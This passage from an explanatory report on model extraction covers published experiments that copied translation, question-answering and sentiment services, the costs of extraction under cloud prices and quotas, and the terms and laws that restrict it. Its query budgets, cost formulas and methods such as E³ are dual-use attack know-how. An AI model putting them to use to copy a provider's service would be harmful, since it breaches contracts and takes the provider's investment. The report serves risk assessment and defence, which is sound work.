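| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | 76.1% | Not tested | 72.7% / 84.7% |

The scores for finding an answer are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between two answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time. The copy achieved only a third of the target's improvement over that baseline with 9,427 queries, and about three-quarters with fifty times as many.

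Hiding the probabilities made little difference. The copy trained on Wikipedia text reached 94.2% fidelity when the sentiment target returned only labels and 94.9% when it returned probabilities.

Most of the copy's knowledge of English came from the public model, as with the copies of live sentiment services. A question-answering network without BERT's training scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, but only 55.9 with random words. A copy that started from BERT scored 79.1 with random words. The quality of the starting model mattered more than whether it matched the target. The target was built on BERT, but starting the copy from XLNet, a stronger model, raised its score on Wikipedia text from 86.1 to 89.2.

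It is less clear why random words carry any useful information. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering target models that differed only in the random elements of training. The models mostly agreed on real questions but often disagreed on nonsense. The nonsense queries on which they agreed made much better training data, so some nonsense triggers behaviour the models share. Human volunteers could make little sense of these queries, though, and matched the models' unanimous answers less than a quarter of the time.

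Live text services have proved about as easy to copy, as Liang and colleagues' sentiment results showed.

### Copies of live translation services

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the public English-to-German translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from a public dataset and trained a copy on the translations it returned.

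The scores use BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column compares the copy's translations with the service's own.

| Service | News: service | News: copy | Talks: service | Talks: copy | Copy against service (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

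On news, each copy scored within half a point of its service. Most sentences have several good translations, so scores of 65 to 69 between copy and service can indicate a close match. In the laboratory, two models trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, while copies scored between 63.2 and 69.7 against their targets. Those experiments translated German talks into English, so they give only a rough baseline for the commercial results.

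The laboratory work also tested extraction by someone who knows little about the target. A copy with a different architecture, trained on parliamentary debates instead of talks, scored 33.8 on talks, compared with the target's 34.6. It needed three times as many queries as the copies trained on talks.

The Nepali-to-English result is the most commercially striking. The best public system at the time scored 15.1, Google scored 22.1 and the copy of Google scored 22.0. The researchers used about 2.1 million Nepali sentences from Wikipedia and the wider web, and needed no human translations. Extraction gave them a far better translator than any they could download, so the motive to copy was much stronger than it is for most printed-text OCR today.

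Extraction also helped fool the services. When an altered sentence misled a copy, it misled the copied service 11% to 23% of the time. Against Google, sentences prepared on a model trained on human translations succeeded 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for sentences prepared on the copy. ZQ-Attack needed no extraction for speech, but in this translation experiment a copy gave the attacker a clear advantage.

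### How a copy can beat its teachers

A copy can also outperform the service it learned from. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) sent commercial services text from a particular domain, such as financial sentences or legal documents, and trained copies on the answers. They then scored both the copies and the services on more text from the same domain, against labels and translations made by people.

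The second service was IBM for sentiment and Bing for translation. The first two rows show accuracy and the last two show BLEU. The cost covers queries to both services.

| Text | Google | Copy of Google | Second service | Copy of second service | Copy of both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.62% | 88.26% | 87.26% | 89.17% | 89.75% | $5 |
| Financial sentences | 68.35% | 83.85% | 58.73% | 85.01% | 89.82% | Free |
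| Law | 30.43 | 31.99 | 34.22 | 35.45 | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | 14.31 | 14.63 | 13.24 | 13.71 | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Every copy outperformed the service or services whose outputs it was trained on. The gains were largest on financial sentences, of which only 1,413 were available for training.

A copy can be more accurate than the service it was trained on because it doesn't have to reproduce every mistake in its training data. Suppose 100 sentences say in different ways that profits rose, and the service labels 70 of them positive and 30 negative because those 30 contain words such as "debt". A copy that learns the general pattern will label all 100 positive, including the 30 that the service got wrong. This works only when the mistakes are scattered. If the service labels every sentence about rising profits negative, the copy will learn to do the same.

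The copies also started from pretrained public language models and were then trained only on the kind of text used in the test, whereas the commercial services had to handle every kind of text.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They show that a copy's error on the new kind of text is at most the service's error on its original kind of text, plus twice the distance between the two kinds, plus the copy's disagreement with the service. This limits the copy's error but can't explain why the copy is more accurate than the service. For the service itself, the disagreement term is zero, so the same formula gives an equal or lower limit.

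Combining services helps when they make different mistakes. If Google's service gives a sentence a 0.4 chance of being positive and IBM's gives it 0.9, the average is 0.65, so the combined label is positive, matching the more confident service. Xu and colleagues trained the copy on both sets of answers without averaging them. In principle, this has the same effect as averaging, because the prediction that best fits both answers is their average. On film reviews, the two methods gave almost identical results, 89.75% and 89.76%.

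A laboratory test supports this. The researchers divided a collection of film reviews into four parts and trained a separate target on each. The targets were 84.51% to 86.60% accurate. A copy that learned from all four targets reached 89.18% accuracy, compared with 88.58% for a copy of a single target trained on the whole collection.

Including a weak service can also make the copy worse. On legal text, the copy of Google and Bing combined beat both services but did worse than the copy of Bing alone, probably because Google's legal translations were much poorer than Bing's.

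The copies had one advantage in this comparison because they were trained and tested on the same narrow kind of text. Xu and colleagues don't show that a copy would beat Google at translating a recipe or a news report. On the financial sentences, a model trained on human labels instead of the services' answers was 97.72% accurate, nearly eight points above the best copy.

Speech researchers use a similar combination to make training data. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) merges transcripts from several recognisers and has a language model correct them.

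### Live services and laboratory targets

Chen's group trained substitutes on the answers of four live speech recognisers, Wallace's group on those of three live translators, and Xu's group on those of two live sentiment services and two live translators. Google's and Bing's translators appear in both translation studies, so the three groups covered nine different services. Hsu's and Krishna's groups used only laboratory targets. The live results are the best evidence that extraction works on products customers can buy. Laboratory experiments provide most of the explanation for why it works, because researchers could change the training data or architecture one at a time.

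The live speech and translation results date from 2019 to 2022, and providers have replaced many of their models since then. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extracted a live speech recogniser. Lack of access may partly explain this, at least for related services that identify a speaker by voice. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon had restricted these services by early 2025. Two smaller vendors did not grant requests to run tests, so the study used public models instead.

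In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied eight hate-speech detectors, including live services from Google and OpenAI, and copied three of the eight with 94% to 96% fidelity. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the attacks and judged the original results slightly overestimated but broadly right.

Much of the recent work on extracting text models now focuses on large language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes how attacks developed from Krishna and colleagues' queries of random words to questions about a particular field. All of these attacks require many queries, most of which look plausible on their own.

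## Costing an extraction: prices, quotas and time

Anyone can estimate the cost of an extraction in advance, because providers publish their prices and many of their quotas. Most providers bill by the month and lower the price per query once a customer passes a threshold. If n₁ queries fall in the first price tier at p₁ each, n₂ in the second at p₂, and so on, the month's bill is

bill = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

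A free allowance counts as a tier with a price of zero. The tiers start again each month, so a job that runs across two months pays the higher early price twice. The shortest time in which an extractor can collect the answers is

time = N / r

where N is the query budget and r is the quota in queries per second. The full cost is the bill, plus the cost of gathering inputs, plus the cost of training the substitute, including the engineer's time.

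Providers differ in what they count as a query. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all charge separately for each kind of analysis, so requesting both labels and faces for one photograph counts as two queries. Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools* counts a 200-page document as 200 transactions.

### Prices and quotas

The image and OCR prices below are per 1,000 images or pages. They come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* and *Document AI pricing*, and from AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* and *Amazon Textract pricing*.

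| Service | First paid tier | Later tiers | Free each month | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Vision, labels | $1.50 | $1.00 above 5 million | 1,000 | September 2025 |
| Google Vision, OCR | $1.50 | $0.60 above 5 million | 1,000 | September 2025 |
| Google Document AI, OCR | $1.50 | $0.60 above 5 million | 1,000 | August 2026 |
| Google Document AI, custom extractor | $30.00 | $20.00 above 1 million | None | August 2026 |
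| Amazon Rekognition, labels or faces | $1.00 | $0.80 above 1 million, $0.60 above 5 million, $0.25 above 35 million | 1,000 for 12 months | July 2026 |
| Amazon Textract, OCR | $1.50 | $0.60 above 1 million | 1,000 for three months | November 2026 |

Cardoso and colleagues, who built DharmaOCR, priced Textract and Google Vision at $1.50 and Google's custom extractor at $30 in March 2026. Those are first-tier prices, so they overstate the bill for a very large job. An older answer on Microsoft's help forum, *Computer Vision (OCR) pricing*, gives a price of $1 per 1,000 transactions up to a million.

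Google also offers new customers up to $300 in credit, according to Google Cloud's *Vision AI*, and Amazon and Microsoft each offer up to $200.

Speech services charge by the length of the recording. The prices below are per hour of audio and come from Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing*, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Pricing* and *Microsoft Speech Services Pricing 2026* by CostBench, a price tracker.

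| Service | Price per hour | Free each month | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, standard | $0.96 | None | August 2026 |
| Google, dynamic batch | $0.18 | None | August 2026 |
| Amazon, streaming | $0.60 | 1 hour for 12 months | August 2026 |
| Amazon, batch | $0.36 | 1 hour for 12 months | August 2026 |
| Microsoft, real-time | $1.00 | 5 hours on the free plan | July 2026 |
| Microsoft, batch | $0.18 | None | July 2026 |

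Batch services transcribe stored recordings. Google's dynamic batch is cheap because Google processes the recordings less urgently. Microsoft's batch price is uncertain. A Microsoft moderator gave it as $0.36 in February 2025, in a customer's forum thread (Penrock, 2025, *Speech to text costing $1/hr is crazy. No bulk available*), but Microsoft may have halved it since.

Default quotas vary more than prices. Google Cloud allows 1,800 images a minute (30 a second) each for label detection and text detection. AWS's *Amazon Textract endpoints and quotas* lists 25 pages a second in Northern Virginia and Oregon, 10 in Ohio, 5 in Ireland and Mumbai, and 1 in other regions. *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists 5 requests a second for some image operations and 50 for custom image models. Microsoft lists 10 predictions a second for Custom Vision's paid plan and 2 for the free one.

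These quotas are starting values. Amazon and Google both accept requests to raise them, though Google may ask for a justification and may refuse. Google's quotas apply to each project separately and were not designed to cap what one organisation can collect. Google describes them as a way to share capacity fairly and prevent overloading.

### Custom models and text

Platforms often charge for a custom model by the hour instead of by the query. Amazon charges $4 for each hour that a custom image model is running. In one AWS example, processing 440,000 images takes about 44 hours, or 10,000 images an hour, which is $0.40 per 1,000 images. At that speed, 12,200 images would cost $4.88. The account running the model pays, so if an outsider copies the model by querying it through the owner's app, the owner is charged for the running time.

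Text services usually charge by the character. For custom text models on AWS's *Amazon Comprehend*, one unit of capacity processes 100 characters a second and costs $0.0005 a second. Classifying 12,200 reviews of 1,000 characters each would take one unit 34 hours and cost $61. Using two units would halve the time and cost the same.

### 12,200 images

The largest query budget in the study of facial-emotion services by Liang and colleagues was about 12,200 photographs, which gave a copy of Microsoft's model 84% fidelity. Google and Amazon charge the same for faces as for labels, so their bills for that many photographs would be:

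- Google: (12,200 − 1,000) × $0.0015 = $16.80
- Amazon: (12,200 − 1,000) × $0.001 = $11.20

A new customer's credit would cover either bill. The queries would take just under seven minutes at Google's default quota and 41 minutes at 5 queries a second, the lower of Amazon's published rates.

An extractor could pay nothing by staying within Google's free allowance of about 33 images a day, and would finish in 13 months. A quota that tight would therefore slow the extraction but not prevent it, and few paying customers could work with it.

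### 26.6 million pages

OCR-IDL reports a cost of $18,000 for running 26,621,635 pages through Textract. At a flat $1.50 per 1,000 pages, the bill would have been $39,932.

Volume tiers probably account for the difference. In August 2021, a few months before the team published, AWS (2021) announced that customers in eight more regions would pay $0.0015 a page for the first million each month and $0.0006 after that. If all the pages had fallen in one billing month, the bill would have been

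1,000,000 × $0.0015 + 25,621,635 × $0.0006 = $16,873

A job lasting about a month probably spans two billing months. If more than a million pages fell in each, a second million would have cost the higher rate of $0.0015 a page, adding $900. That would bring the total to $17,773, which rounds to the reported $18,000.

Over 30 days, the team averaged 10.3 pages a second. AWS has since raised the default quota for single-page text detection in Northern Virginia from 10 pages a second to 25. At 10 pages a second the job would take 30.8 days, so the quota may have limited the team's speed, although the team could have used a different region or negotiated a higher limit. At 25 pages a second it would take 12.3 days, and in a region limited to one page a second it would take 308 days.

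The type of answer requested affects the cost far more than the discount does. Sending the same pages to Google's custom extractor, which returns chosen fields, would cost about $542,000 in a single month.

### 1,000 hours of speech

A thousand hours of audio is 60,000 minutes, below the 500,000 minutes at which Google's first volume discount starts. Google would charge $960 for standard recognition or $180 for dynamic batch. Amazon would charge about $600 for streaming or $360 for batch, and Microsoft $1,000 in real time or $180 in batch at the 2026 price.

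Short recordings can cost more per hour of audio. Amazon bills at least 15 seconds for each request, so 1,000 hours cut into five-second clips would be billed as 3,000 hours, or about $1,080 at the batch rate. Google rounds up only to the next second.

With live streaming, the time depends on how many streams the service accepts at once. One stream would take 1,000 hours, or nearly 42 days, and ten would take just over four days. Stored recordings don't have to play in real time, but the wait depends on the provider's queue.

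### What the same labels cost elsewhere

Human labelling has no standard price. On *Amazon Augmented AI*, AWS's human-review service, each vendor sets its own. The estimates below assume that a labeller costs $15 an hour, takes five seconds to label a photograph, types 40 words a minute, and needs four hours to transcribe an hour of speech.

For open-weight models, the OCR figures use the running costs reported for olmOCR ($190 per million pages) and DharmaOCR Full ($788 per million pages). The photograph and speech figures assume a graphics processor (GPU) rented at $3 an hour that processes ten photographs a second or transcribes 50 hours of speech in an hour.

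| Job | Query bill | People | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,200 photographs | $11–17 | $254 | $1 |
| 26.6 million pages | $17,773 (Textract) | $10.4 million | $5,058–20,978 |
| 1,000 hours of speech | $180–1,000 | $60,000 | $60 |

Labelling by API is cheaper than labelling by people under a wide range of assumptions. At $15 an hour, the $0.0015 price of an API call would pay for 0.36 seconds of a person's time, which isn't enough to look at a photograph. Human labels can be better, though, and a project may need fewer of them. For OCR, few people would pay typists $10 million when software can generate pages whose text is already known.

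Open-weight models are much closer to the services in price, and are cheaper for two of the three jobs. But someone who wants to reproduce a service's own mistakes still has to pay for its answers.

### Whether extraction is really cheap

These comparisons cover only the cost of labels. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* that other researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective extraction is. An extractor still has to find suitable inputs and train a model, as any developer would. Some methods generate artificial inputs when suitable ones are hard to find, but these methods can need 20 million queries and long training. Sophisticated methods may also take more expertise than training a model from scratch.

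The first part of this argument can be put as a formula. Suppose a developer would need the same inputs and the same training whether the labels came from people or from a service. If a human label costs h and a query costs p, extraction saves only

N × (h − p)

For the 12,200 photographs, the saving is $254 − $17 = $237, less than many engineers cost per day. The saving is much larger when labels require an expert, such as a radiologist, or when the service's answers are better than any the developer could otherwise get, as with Google's Nepali translations.

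Zhu and colleagues then present a much cheaper method, E³, which weakens the second part of their own argument. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, against a target they had trained to 94.97% accuracy. The bills in the table are calculated from their query budgets at Amazon's current image prices.

| Method | Source of the query images | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Bill |
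|---|---|---|---|---|
| E³ | Same kind as the target's | 50,000 | 95.48% | $49 |
| E³ | Other public photographs | 100,000 | 94.37% | $99 |
| Marich | Other public photographs | 100,000 | 90.66% | $99 |
| *CloudLeak* method | Altered photographs | 500,000 | 87.65% | $499 |
| DFME | Generated by a model | 20 million | 40.61% | About $13,200 |

When no photographs of the target's kind are available, E³ uses a language model to compare the class names in a large public collection with the target's, and draws more photographs from the closest classes. To save time, it trains the copy on small, low-resolution crops first and moves to full resolution near the end.

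E³ also makes the target's answers more informative without sending more queries. A confident classifier might return 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 for three classes, and the two small numbers have little effect on a copy's training. E³ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 2, the three become 0.887, 0.085 and 0.028, so the differences between the unlikely classes affect training more. The experiments used much larger values of τ, 100 and 1,000. The method needs scores for every class, so it doesn't help against a service that returns only a label.

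Marich, a 2023 method, already used 100,000 queries, so the drop from 20 million is less of a breakthrough than it appears. E³ was 3.7 points more accurate than Marich and took less than half the running time. E³ did less well on a harder collection with 100 classes. Using other public photographs, its best version reached 74.94%, compared with the target's 77.33%, and that version left out the low-resolution stage.

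All of these targets were laboratory models that returned full probabilities for very small images. In the 50,000-query result, the copy may also have learned from the same images as the target, since CIFAR-10's training set contains exactly 50,000 images. That would have made extraction easier.

On the evidence so far, the query fee for copying an image classifier is small, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, that doesn't make the whole project cheap. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $8,000, compared with Google's query fee of $16.80. Computing costs need not be large either. Cardoso and colleagues ran each supervised training job on a machine with a single H200, a data-centre GPU.

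### Which limit an extractor meets first

Price is the main obstacle when each answer is expensive or the job is very large. Google charges $0.75 for each bank statement it reads, so 12,200 statements would cost $9,150, over 500 times as much as the same number of photographs. A million pages would cost $30,000 at the custom extractor's prices.

Quotas matter for jobs of millions of queries, especially in regions with low limits, but hardly matter for jobs of thousands unless they run on a free plan. Microsoft's free image plan allows 20 transactions a minute, so 12,200 transactions would take just over ten hours. Microsoft's price list for China, *Azure AI Services*, also gives a limit of 5,000 transactions a month for the free plan, at which the same job would run into a third month.

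For most custom models, such as those trained on a factory's products, medical images or private business forms, the extractor will run out of suitable data before running out of money. For models that handle ordinary faces, street scenes or film reviews, public datasets contain more inputs than the extractor needs.

Training limits an extraction when inputs and answers are both plentiful. Copies of Amazon's sentiment model trained on the same answers reached 43% or 81% fidelity depending on the training algorithm, so more queries would have been a poor way to improve the weaker copy. An assessor who only multiplies the query budget by the price will therefore underestimate the difficulty of copying a custom model and may overestimate how well the price protects a general one.

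### What higher prices would do

To make the 12,200-photograph extraction cost $10,000, Google would have to charge about $0.82 an image, nearly 550 times its current price. A shop that analyses a million photographs a month would then pay about $820,000 a month instead of about $1,500.

Smaller increases have the same fault, because an extractor pays once while an honest customer pays every month. Penrock, whose company makes a note-taking app for doctors, complained that $1 an hour for transcription was already bankrupting it. Doubling that price would add $1,000 to the cost of an extraction that uses 1,000 hours of speech, but it would add $10,000 a month to the bill of a company that transcribes 10,000 hours a month.

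Dropping volume discounts would target large jobs better, and would have raised the OCR-IDL bill from about $17,800 to $39,900. But it would also raise the bill of every honest customer who sends more than a million pages a month, and these customers can often move to another provider. Microsoft does the opposite for speech. Its *Enterprise-grade voice intelligence you can trust at global scale* lists plans for customers who commit to 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 hours a month.

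Higher prices can even strengthen the motive to copy. Suppose an extraction needs N queries at price p and has fixed costs F for data, training and labour. Ignoring the cost of running the copy, it pays for itself once the owner would otherwise have bought more than

N + F / p

queries. With N = 12,200, F = $8,000 and p = $0.0015, that is about 5.3 million images. If the price doubles, it falls to about 2.7 million, so customers with half the workload would now save money by making a copy.

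## Checking who may query and on what terms

A provider also decides who may become a customer and what customers may do with the answers. An assessor can check who is accepted by trying to open an account, but has to read several contracts to check the rules on use, because providers spread them over general terms, service terms and separate lists of services.

### Who can open an account

For most image, OCR and speech services, a customer signs up online, enters a payment method and starts querying. A working card is weak evidence of who the customer is. AWS (2026) requires accurate information at registration and in requests for higher quotas. Google can require customers it considers risky to pay more often or buy credits in advance. In September 2026 it added attempts to avoid fees or usage limits to its reasons for doing this, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes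 to companies' terms.

A service's operator and contract may vary by country. In AWS's Beijing region, customers accept service terms from Sinnet, a separate company. Anyone who uses those services to offer generative AI in China must also complete any security assessments and filings that Chinese law requires.

A customer may also buy through a reseller. Google's authorised resellers set their own prices, and only some of their customers also have a direct agreement with Google. In July 2026 Google Cloud clarified its partner terms on abuse by customers who haven't accepted Google's own terms. AWS (2018) dealt with a similar problem by publishing separate licence terms that bind a reseller's customers directly. An assessor should therefore record whether each buyer has a contract with the provider, the reseller or both.

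General models may also be sold through another company's cloud. Customers who use Anthropic's Claude Platform through AWS accept Anthropic's terms, and the two companies may share account and usage information. If a model is available through several clouds, the one with the fewest checks determines how exposed the model is.

### Microsoft's approval process for face recognition

Microsoft checks customers much more closely for face recognition. New customers have had to apply for approval since 21 June 2022, and existing customers had a year to get it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) lists the features that need approval, including Verify, which checks whether two faces belong to the same person, and Identify, which looks for a face in a known group. Celebrity recognition also needs approval.

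To qualify, a customer must already work directly with a Microsoft account team. The applicant chooses an intended use on a form and gives an email address that belongs to the organisation. Microsoft usually replies within five to ten business days, and it can refuse at its sole discretion.

The rules for face detection, which finds faces without identifying them, are less clear. One Microsoft page offers it without registration, but *What is the Azure Face service?* restricts the whole service to approved customers. A test account would show which rule Microsoft applies.

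Microsoft designed the process to prevent misuse of face recognition, and separately bans use by US police departments. The process only partly protects the model from being copied. It keeps out anonymous accounts and lets Microsoft identify a customer to pursue. But the review concerns the customer's intended use, so a company approved to run a door-entry system could also save the service's outputs and train a model on them.

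AWS instead uses its contract to forbid police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. This limits what a customer may do but doesn't reduce the number of people who can query the model.

### What the clauses forbid

The table compares AWS's service terms of May 2026 with the terms that Google Cloud applies to its AI and machine-learning services.

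| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | A named list that includes Rekognition, Textract, Transcribe, Comprehend and Translate | AI and machine-learning services, which Google lists on a separate page |
| Training on answers | No generating content "for the express purpose of training an AI model or service", or to develop a substantially similar one, unless the service permits it | No using a service to develop a similar or competing product; no using its output to replace a Google model or to create or improve a similar one |
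| Extracting the model | No extracting or deriving models, parameters or weights, and no reproducing training data | No reverse engineering, and no extracting components of a service or its models |
| Benchmarking | Allowed, if any publication includes everything needed to repeat the test and AWS may test the customer's products in return | Allowed on similar conditions, but the customer must run the test itself and may not run it for a very large cloud provider without Google's consent |

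AWS's list names whole services, so it covers the custom models that customers train in Rekognition and Comprehend. The only part of SageMaker, AWS's general platform for building models, on the list is an agent that helps customise models, so the clauses on training and extraction don't seem to cover an ordinary model that a customer trains and hosts in SageMaker. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that AWS left both clauses unchanged when it revised its terms in June.

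Google makes one exception to its ban on competing products. Customers may build them on its general machine-learning platform, formerly called Vertex AI, if they don't use a model that Google trained and kept closed. The exception doesn't apply to the other two restrictions.

Google added a section on AI use restrictions to its terms in June 2023 and revised it three times in 2024, after most of the live extractions described above. One of those studies might breach today's terms even if it complied with the terms in force at the time.

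Microsoft places Azure under its Universal License Terms for Online Services, which have a separate section on generative AI. An assessor has to check whether that section's definition includes Image Analysis, Document Intelligence or Speech before applying it to them. A clause in Microsoft's 2023 consumer agreement, reported by DailyAI, forbids using Microsoft's AI services or their data to "create, train, or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service". Because the clause is from a consumer agreement, it isn't evidence of what an Azure customer has agreed to.

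Specialist companies can set different limits. Microsoft sells image-generation models from Black Forest Labs under terms that forbid customers to generate training data for models with "substantially similar functionality". Those terms would apparently let a customer generate pictures to train a defect detector, whereas AWS's wording would forbid generating them for that purpose. Specialist OCR and speech companies such as ABBYY and Deepgram also have their own contracts. The points to compare are whether a ban covers all models or only similar ones, and whether it applies to the purpose of a query or to any later use of the answer.

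### Four cases

A competitor that trains a speech recogniser on transcripts from Amazon Transcribe or Google's Speech-to-Text commits the clearest breach of the terms. It generated the transcripts to train a model, and the model competes with the service.

It's less clear whether the competitor also breaks the rule against extracting a model. Solving equations for the weights of a logistic regression plainly derives its parameters. But a new network trained on transcripts has its own parameters, so a lawyer could argue that the competitor extracted nothing. The training clauses already cover the competitor, so the question doesn't need settling here, but it could matter under a contract that forbids only reverse engineering.

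Whether a university may publish a dataset labelled by a cloud service depends mostly on why it collected the labels. AWS treats the output as the customer's own content and has no general ban on publishing it. If the university collected the labels to measure a service's accuracy, as the HAPI team did, AWS's benchmarking clause allows publication if it includes enough detail to repeat the test. If the university collected them so that others could train models, as with OCR-IDL, AWS's current wording appears to forbid publication without permission. Google's clauses are harder to apply because the university may not train a model itself. Google makes customers responsible for their end users, but someone who downloads a public dataset may not count as an end user.

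Suppose a company has used Textract for three years to process invoices and wants to train a small internal model on the stored results. It can argue that training wasn't the "express purpose" of generating them, because it needed them to pay its bills. But sending another 50,000 pages just to obtain labels would probably breach AWS's terms, even if the company only used the model internally, because the first part of the clause isn't limited to competing models.

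Google's wording is stricter about output customers already have, because it restricts how they use output regardless of when they obtained it. An internal model that lets the company stop paying for Document AI would replace a Google model. Google lets customers use its own tuning and distillation features where a service offers them, but Google owns the intellectual property in the resulting model.

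Researchers who test extraction on their own custom models, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2016, put no other customer at risk, but they may still breach today's terms. Google owns the intellectual property in models that customers train with its existing technology, although only the customer may use them. AWS bans model extraction and makes no exception for a customer's own model in Rekognition or Comprehend.

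The researcher has more freedom with a model built without Google's technology. Google claims no ownership of such a model, but its ban on extracting components doesn't expressly exempt it. Neither of AWS's two clauses seems to cover a model hosted on SageMaker. On the other services, the researcher would need written permission to be sure. The right to benchmark covers measuring how well a service works, but probably not building a copy.

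### What a provider can do about a breach

The quickest remedy is to cut off access. Google may immediately suspend or terminate a customer's AI services if it suspects competing use or reverse engineering. It may do the same to generative services if it suspects that the customer has used output to build a similar model. For other services, Google Cloud's 2025 general terms allow immediate suspension once the customer is actually in breach.

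Google used to have to give a customer 30 days to correct a material breach before ending the whole contract. ConductAtlas found that since September 2026 Google can end it immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer can't correct the breach. A completed extraction might count as such a breach, since the customer can't give back what the copied model has learned. Google may also end a cloud customer's contract with 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so it doesn't need to prove extraction to do so.

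AWS can demand information to verify that a customer is complying with its terms. It can also ask a customer to remove content that violates a material term, and may remove the content or suspend the service if the customer hasn't acted within two business days. AWS counts output as the customer's content, so the removal rule could apply to a collection of labels stored on AWS, but not to a copy on the customer's own computer.

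Damages are a weak threat under Google's 2025 general terms, which exclude claims for lost revenue and profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap would be $16.80 for a customer who bought only the 12,200 image queries in the earlier costing, and it could be zero for a customer who used free credit.

The cap on damages doesn't apply to fraud or to infringement of the other side's intellectual property, so Google would have a strong reason to present an extraction as theft of a trade secret as well as a breach of contract. The cap also doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering the customer to stop using the copy.

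### Someone who only has the answers

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Downloading a public dataset of Textract's outputs doesn't bind someone to AWS's terms, so AWS would ordinarily have a contract claim only against the customer who collected the outputs. It might also have a claim against an outsider who knowingly persuaded the customer to break the agreement. Similarly, an outsider who queries a factory's custom defect detector through the factory's app may have agreed only to the factory's terms, so those terms need their own ban on extraction.

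Copyright is unlikely to protect simple answers. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that facts cannot be copyrighted and that a compilation needs some creativity in its selection or arrangement. A label such as "happiness" is too short to qualify. An OCR transcript repeats words that someone else wrote, so any copyright in the text belongs to that person or to whoever acquired the rights. Longer machine-written answers may also lack protection, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The extracted model's weights are also not a literal copy of the service's weights.

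EU law also protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble. But in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that investment in creating the data doesn't count. A provider's spending on a model that produces labels looks more like investment in creating data than in collecting it, although the court wasn't considering machine-learning services.

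Trade-secret law offers the provider more protection. A model's weights can be a trade secret, though its answers are hardly secret once customers have them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering but forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, which include breaching a duty to maintain secrecy. Courts haven't settled whether a standard ban on reverse engineering creates such a duty, or whether a model that imitates a secret model contains the secret.

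The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes reproduced part of Compulife's secret database, whereas a substitute model only approximates the service's behaviour.

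An outsider can also be liable for acquiring a trade secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly. EU law has a similar rule. A researcher who downloads an openly licensed dataset in good faith is therefore in a much stronger position than a competitor who pays a contractor to collect a dataset. Both would benefit if a court decided that the answers don't contain the secret.

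Even the contract claim against the original customer is open to challenge in the United States, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims that assert rights equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence against a buyer who had copied telephone listings that copyright didn't protect. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court rejected a contract claim over song lyrics that Genius had transcribed but didn't own.

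A provider that forbids customers to copy unprotected answers is in a similar position to Genius. A ban on building a rival model restricts more than copying, which may help it hold up in court, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on such a ban for a prediction API.

### Whether the clauses go too far

Providers have a reasonable case for some restriction. A provider that has paid for data and training sells each answer for a fraction of a cent, and a rival who buys enough answers may match its quality, as the Nepali translations showed. Without a contractual ban, the provider would have to rely more on higher prices or stricter vetting, which both burden customers who don't intend to copy. A ban also tells honest companies what is prohibited, and it lets the provider act before it can prove in court how someone trained a model.

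The objection is strongest where the terms also restrict customers who aren't competitors. In most markets, customers may replace a supplier that becomes too expensive by doing the work themselves. Google's terms forbid a company to use the service's output to build an internal model that replaces the service, and AWS's terms forbid generating output to train almost any model.

AWS's terms are also one-sided about training. By default, AWS may use content customers send to Rekognition, Textract, Transcribe and Comprehend to improve those services, although customers can opt out. AWS promises not to use that content to compete with customers' products. Google promises not to train on customers' data without permission, so its terms are less one-sided in this respect.

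Terms of service can hinder research because careful researchers follow them, while a determined copier may not. Google's benchmarking clause bars customers from having an outside laboratory run tests for them, which makes independent checking harder. A research exception could allow extraction tests on a customer's own model, with a query limit and advance notice to the provider. This would protect other customers' models and still produce evidence of how vulnerable the service is to extraction.

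The EU Data Act also lets European customers move their data and digital assets to another cloud provider. Google's terms apply this right to customers with billing addresses in the European Economic Area, but exclude anything protected by Google's intellectual property. A customer could take its labelled photographs but perhaps not the custom model it trained with Google's technology. Courts have not yet settled whether the Act permits that exclusion, or whether competition law limits bans on using a service's outputs to train models.

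## Choosing defences

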